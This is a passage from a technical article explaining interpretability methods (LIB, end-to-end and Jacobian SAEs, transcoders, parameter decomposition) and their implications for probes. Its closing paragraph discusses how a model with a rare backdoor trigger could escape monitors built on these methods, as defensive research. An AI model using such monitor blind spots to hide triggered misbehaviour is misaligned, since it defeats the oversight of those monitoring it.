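The companion paper describes a third kind of degeneracy, in which several ReLU neurons are always active on the same inputs, but LIB removes only the first two kinds. Bushnaq and colleagues expect trained networks to contain many degeneracies, because singular learning theory predicts that training favours them. They conjecture that removing these degeneracies makes a network easier to understand.

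To turn this into a method, they assume that they can average activations and gradients separately and treat each layer on its own. They acknowledge that these assumptions are strong, although other researchers have used them with some success.

### How to compute the basis

The algorithm starts at the last layer, where it only centres the activations and rotates them to their principal components. It then works backwards through the network. At each earlier layer, it has six steps:

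1. Subtract the average activation.
2. Rotate to the principal components and drop those with almost no variance.
3. Divide each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation. This is called whitening, and it gives every direction a variance of 1.
4. For each input, compute the Jacobian, a table of gradients. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the gradient of coordinate i in the next layer's new basis with respect to whitened coordinate j in this layer.
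5. Stack the Jacobians for all inputs into one tall matrix and take its singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions in the current layer, the right singular vectors, and a singular value for each that measures its overall effect on the next layer.
6. Rotate to the right singular vectors, drop those with singular values near zero, and multiply each remaining coordinate by its singular value.

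As a formula, the new coordinates are

f̂ = S V D^(−½) U (f − average of f),

where U rotates to the principal components, D contains their variances, V rotates to the right singular vectors and S contains the singular values.

The first three steps are the same as in ICA, but LIB then bases the rotation on how the activations affect the next layer rather than on the shape of their distribution.

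This rotation should also reduce the number of connections between layers. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the next layer, which is also the last, computes

y₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂.

Each output depends on both inputs, so there are four connections. PCA can't reduce this number, because the variance is the same in every direction. The right singular vectors are the sum and the difference, u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. In these coordinates, y₁ = 2.83u and y₂ = 1.41v, so only two connections remain. LIB always separates the connections this way if the layers are linear. For nonlinear layers, the best rotation can differ from input to input, and Bushnaq and colleagues call their choice a guess and haven't proved that it is the sparsest.

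LIB also doesn't depend on the coordinates we start with. If we double a neuron's activation and halve the weights applied to it, the network behaves as before, but the principal components change. After whitening, the activations from any two starting coordinate systems differ only by a rotation, which the singular value decomposition undoes. The result is the same apart from sign flips, as long as no two singular values are equal. Sparse probing on LIB coordinates would therefore give the same result from any starting coordinates, unlike sparse probing on neurons or principal components.

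### A direction that the next layer doesn't use

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with mean zero. The first, x₁, has variance 100, but the next layer doesn't use it. The second, x₂, has variance 1, and the next layer computes 3x₂.

PCA ranks x₁ first, since it has 99% of the variance. LIB whitens the coordinates to x₁/10 and x₂. The Jacobian is (0, 3) for every input, so the singular values are 0 and 3, and LIB drops x₁ and keeps the single coordinate 3x₂. This table shows the AUC of each coordinate for two labels:

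| Label | First principal component, x₁ | Second principal component, x₂ | LIB coordinate, 3x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ is positive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ is positive | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A probe on both principal components can learn either label, but a probe on the LIB coordinate cannot learn the first, however much data it has. A probe on only the top principal component cannot learn the second label, because dropping the other component loses the one coordinate that the network uses.

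For the directions that the LIB keeps, the change of basis is an invertible linear map, so an unpenalised linear probe gives the same scores as before. An L2 penalty can change the scores, because ridge regression shrinks low-variance coordinates the most, and whitening followed by scaling gives each LIB coordinate a variance equal to its squared singular value. If λ/n is 1, a coordinate with a singular value of 3 keeps 90% of its unpenalised contribution to the score, while one with a singular value of 0.1 keeps 1%. Both would keep 50% if the coordinates were whitened but not scaled. A ridge probe in the LIB would thus give more weight to directions with a large effect on the next layer. This might help it find directions that the network uses, but Bushnaq and colleagues didn't test penalised probes.

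In a transformer, LIB will rarely delete a direction as cleanly as in this example. The residual stream copies information past each attention and MLP layer, and LIB treats this copy as part of the next layer. LIB therefore keeps a direction that the next MLP doesn't use if a later layer uses it. The algorithm runs backwards because the directions it can drop at one layer depend on those it has already dropped at later layers. By default, the code also treats a principal component as zero only if its value is below 10⁻¹⁵. On a language model, LIB would probably remove few directions, so its main effect on a probe would come from how it rotates and scales the rest.

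### The interaction graph

The second part of the method represents the network as a graph. The nodes are the LIB coordinates of each layer, which Bushnaq and colleagues call features, and the edges measure how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next.

They measure this with integrated gradients. For one input, let fⱼ be the value of feature j, and let Fᵢ be the function that computes feature i in the next layer. The attribution of feature i to feature j is

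Aᵢⱼ = fⱼ × (the average of ∂Fᵢ/∂fⱼ as all the features grow in proportion from zero to their actual values).

For example, suppose F = f₁f₂, with f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 3. The gradient with respect to f₁ is f₂, which grows from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. The attribution to f₁ is therefore 2 × 1.5 = 3, and the attribution to f₂ is also 3. They add up to 6, the output. If we had used only the gradients at the end point, each attribution would be 6 and the total would be 12, twice the output.

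An edge's size is the root mean square of its attributions over the dataset. In a plain average, attributions of 5 on one input and −5 on another would cancel out, and an important connection would look absent.

To compare bases, the team removed edges in order of size, smallest first, until the network's performance dropped below a set level. To remove the edge from feature j to feature i, they set j to zero when computing i but left it unchanged when computing everything else. The fewer edges a basis needs, the more sparsely its features interact. They also ran a standard clustering algorithm on the graph to look for modules, which are groups of features that interact mostly with each other.

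### Modular addition and CIFAR-10

The first test used five small transformers, trained from different random seeds to add two numbers modulo 113. Researchers already know that such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so most features in a good basis should each have a single frequency.

LIB was better than PCA at leaving out irrelevant directions. In the layer between attention and the MLP, the team inspected the first 25 features of each model and counted those with incoming edges but no outgoing ones. Across the five models, they found 14 in the PCA basis and 3 in the LIB, though they call this a rough measure. PCA also had many irrelevant features just before the final linear map, but running PCA after that map would fix this.

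The features weren't clearly easier to interpret. The team took the top ten features in each layer and counted those for which one frequency explained more than 90% of the variance:

| Basis | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIB | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

LIB's overall lead comes entirely from the last model. The results for interactions were also mixed. LIB needed fewer edges across the attention layer in all five models, but across the MLP in only three. The clustering separated the frequencies well in the model the team had picked as its best example, and less clearly in the others.

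The second test used image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles. LIB needed fewer edges than PCA in every layer of all five networks. About 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

This test also included a probe for telling animals from vehicles. In each layer, one LIB direction was almost solely responsible for the distinction. In the final layer, that direction alone had an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the network's full output. In the PCA basis, the distinction was spread over several directions.

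The 0.932 may not be evidence for LIB over PCA. If "final layer" means the output layer, the LIB and PCA bases are identical there, because the LIB algorithm starts with the principal components of that layer. The better evidence for LIB is that PCA spread the distinction out and LIB didn't.

The team also tested whether the network uses the direction. The label explained only 54% of the variance along it, so the rest could have been noise or a second function. They replaced each picture's value along the direction with the average for its true category, animal or vehicle, and the network's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising because the replacement gives the network part of the answer, but accuracy couldn't have risen if later computation didn't depend on the direction.

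These classifiers are weak, however. They correctly classified 46.6 to 48.4% of the test images, compared with 41% for logistic regression on the pixels. A network that depends on simple cues such as hue and brightness may be unusually easy to describe with a few directions.

### GPT-2 small

The results on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream, were much worse. The first four LIB directions in the middle of the network were easy to interpret, but they represented only a token's position in the text. One marked the first token, one grew steadily with position, and two rose and fell in waves. Position explained about 97% of their variance, and PCA found very similar directions.

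The team could make little sense of most of the other features. For example, one feature had its highest values mainly on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H. Neither pattern predicted which texts gave the feature intermediate values, so both were probably wrong as descriptions of it. The features were about as hard to interpret as the principal components.

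The interactions were also dense. The team could remove 80 to 95% of the edges in either basis before the model's prediction loss rose by 0.1, which they consider a large increase. LIB required slightly fewer edges in most MLP layers and some early attention layers. Its advantage was more consistent on TinyStories-1M, a much smaller language model, perhaps because the team could use more data to compute the basis. They didn't repeat the GPT-2 test with more data, but they write that the graph would still be too dense for their purposes even if the share of removable edges rose from 80% to 90%.

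Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that LIB is promising on toy models but unsuitable for large language models in its current form. They suspect that the assumption of no more features than dimensions was wrong, and they hoped to develop an overcomplete version. Superposition would explain the result, but LIB could also have failed for other reasons, such as its two independence assumptions or its choice of rotation for nonlinear layers.

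### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

An SAE can have more latents than the activations have dimensions and still take the network's computation into account if we change its training objective. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. They trained this end-to-end SAE to minimise the difference between the network's predictions before and after the replacement, rather than the error in the activations. They kept the usual L1 penalty on the latents and held the network's own weights fixed.

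This creates a new risk. The reconstruction might lead to the right predictions by a different route through the later layers, in which case the latents would describe a computation that the network doesn't normally perform. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version that has to reproduce the activations of all later layers. These are their results for three SAEs in the middle of GPT-2 small:

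| SAE | Active latents per token (L0) | Latents in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, also matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active latents as the ordinary one for a similar effect on the network's predictions. This advantage is partly to be expected, since only their training included those predictions. But in automated tests, the latents of the third SAE were at least as easy to interpret as ordinary ones. The main drawback was that training took 2 to 3.5 times longer.

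The plain end-to-end SAE did take a different route through the network. It reproduced later activations much worse than the ordinary SAE, and training it from another seed produced quite different latents. Adding the reconstruction error at later layers to the loss largely solved both problems.

Braun and colleagues also found a real counterpart to x₁ in the example above. In a later layer of GPT-2 small, the first principal component has very large values at the first token of a text, but its exact value hardly matters at all other positions. Replacing its values at those positions with values from other texts changed the model's predictions less than doing the same for any of the other top 30 components.

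The ordinary SAE still reproduced this component accurately. The end-to-end SAE that also matched later layers did so only at the first token, where the correlation between the original and the reconstruction was 0.996, compared with 0.262 at other positions. In a map of the two dictionaries, a cluster of directions pointing partly away from this component contained 593 latents from the ordinary SAE and only 2 from the end-to-end one. The ordinary SAE thus devoted hundreds of latents to a component that the model barely uses.

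### Transcoders and Jacobian SAEs

A transcoder imitates one of the network's MLPs instead of reconstructing activations. It learns to produce the MLP's output from the same input, using a much wider hidden layer in which few units are active at a time. Its latents therefore describe steps in that MLP's computation. If an input direction has no effect on the MLP, representing it does not reduce the transcoder's error, even if other parts of the network use that direction.

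Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a transcoder latent doesn't tell us which features in the MLP's input produced which features in its output. They train two SAEs together, one on the MLP's input x and one on its output y, with the loss

L = error in x + error in y + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|.

Here Jᵢⱼ is the gradient of output latent i with respect to input latent j, and k is the number of latents each SAE may activate at once. The last term favours pairs of dictionaries in which each output latent depends on few input latents. This is also one of LIB's aims, but LIB is limited to a rotation, whereas Jacobian SAEs learn overcomplete dictionaries.

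With 32,000 latents in each SAE, the full table of gradients would have about a billion entries for every token. But only k latents are active in each SAE, so Farnik and colleagues need to compute only k × k entries, or 1,024 for k = 32. Training a pair of SAEs took 72 minutes on a small model, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the method made the connections between latents much sparser, with only a slight loss in reconstruction quality. The latents were about as easy to interpret as those of ordinary SAEs. The method also achieved much sparser connections in trained networks than in randomised ones. This result is preliminary but encouraging, because Heap and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores often don't distinguish between the two.

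Each SAE is still trained to reconstruct its own activations. In the earlier example, x₁ has most of the variance, so training a Jacobian SAE would strongly favor keeping it. A latent for x₁ would have no connections to the output latents, but a probe could still use it. Jacobian SAEs thus add information about which latents the MLP uses without discarding the rest.

### Decomposing the weights

All of these methods look for directions in the activations. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into parts, only a few of which should matter for any one input. The idea is closely related to the theory behind LIB, which removes directions that have no effect for any input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for parts of the weights that have no effect for *some* inputs.

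That method needed too much computation and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that scales better and is less sensitive. It also recovered the known mechanisms of toy models better, but the networks it was used on were only slightly larger than those in the earlier work.

The newest version, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), is the first to work on a full language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

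W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each part computes one weighted sum of the activations, v·x, and writes the result along one direction, u. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

For each input, training looks for a small set of parts that is enough to produce the network's output, whichever of the other parts are removed. Suppose one of those other parts adds 5 to a later value and another subtracts 5. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it, so the network depends on them. Stochastic decomposition looks for such cases by removing random combinations, while VPD searches for the combinations that change the output most.

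Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders. They report that VPD gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy under standard training, that its parts were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' features, and that feature splitting was less common. Some parts covered several attention heads, which methods that study one head at a time would miss. They also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. They argue that this kind of edit is harder with a transcoder because it is a separate network and doesn't describe the original weights.

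### What a probe would lose or gain

Researchers have hardly used probes to test these methods. LIB has a direction that separates animals from vehicles, but that covers only one label in a weak image classifier. The main results for end-to-end SAEs, Jacobian SAEs and VPD concern reconstruction, sparsity, interpretability and editing, so they don't show whether a probe would work better.

We can still work out what each method would do with x₁ in the earlier example, where x₁ has most of the variance but no later layer uses it:

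| Method | What it has to preserve | What happens to x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | the layer's activations | keeps it |
| LIB | the effect on the next layer | deletes it |
| End-to-end SAE | the network's predictions | has no reason to keep it |
| Transcoder | the output of one MLP | has no reason to keep it |
| Jacobian SAEs | the input and output of one MLP | keep it, without connections |
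| VPD | the weights and the network's output | has no reason to read it |

Leaving out such directions could make a probe more reliable, because a probe on an end-to-end SAE would have fewer opportunities to learn misleading cues that are present in the activations but that the model doesn't use. Text length is a possible example, since it misled several of Kantamneni and colleagues' probes. Braun and colleagues found a group of GPT-2 latents that mostly responded to late positions in a text, 91 from the ordinary SAE and 18 from the end-to-end one, though there may be more outside that group.

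A direct test would be to train an ordinary SAE and an end-to-end SAE with the same width and L0, then compare probes on their latents across the 113 tasks, including those with distribution shift. The comparison should include a probe on raw activations, because an end-to-end SAE could beat an ordinary one and still lose information that a probe needs.

That loss could be serious for a monitor. All of these methods use a sample of data to determine what matters. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a rare trigger appears, and the sample doesn't contain the trigger. If the trigger has its own direction, that direction never varies in the sample, so LIB would drop it in its second step. Training wouldn't push an end-to-end SAE to learn the direction either, since ignoring it doesn't affect any of the predictions in training. The raw activations would still contain the direction, and a probe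 trained on a few examples of the trigger could find it.
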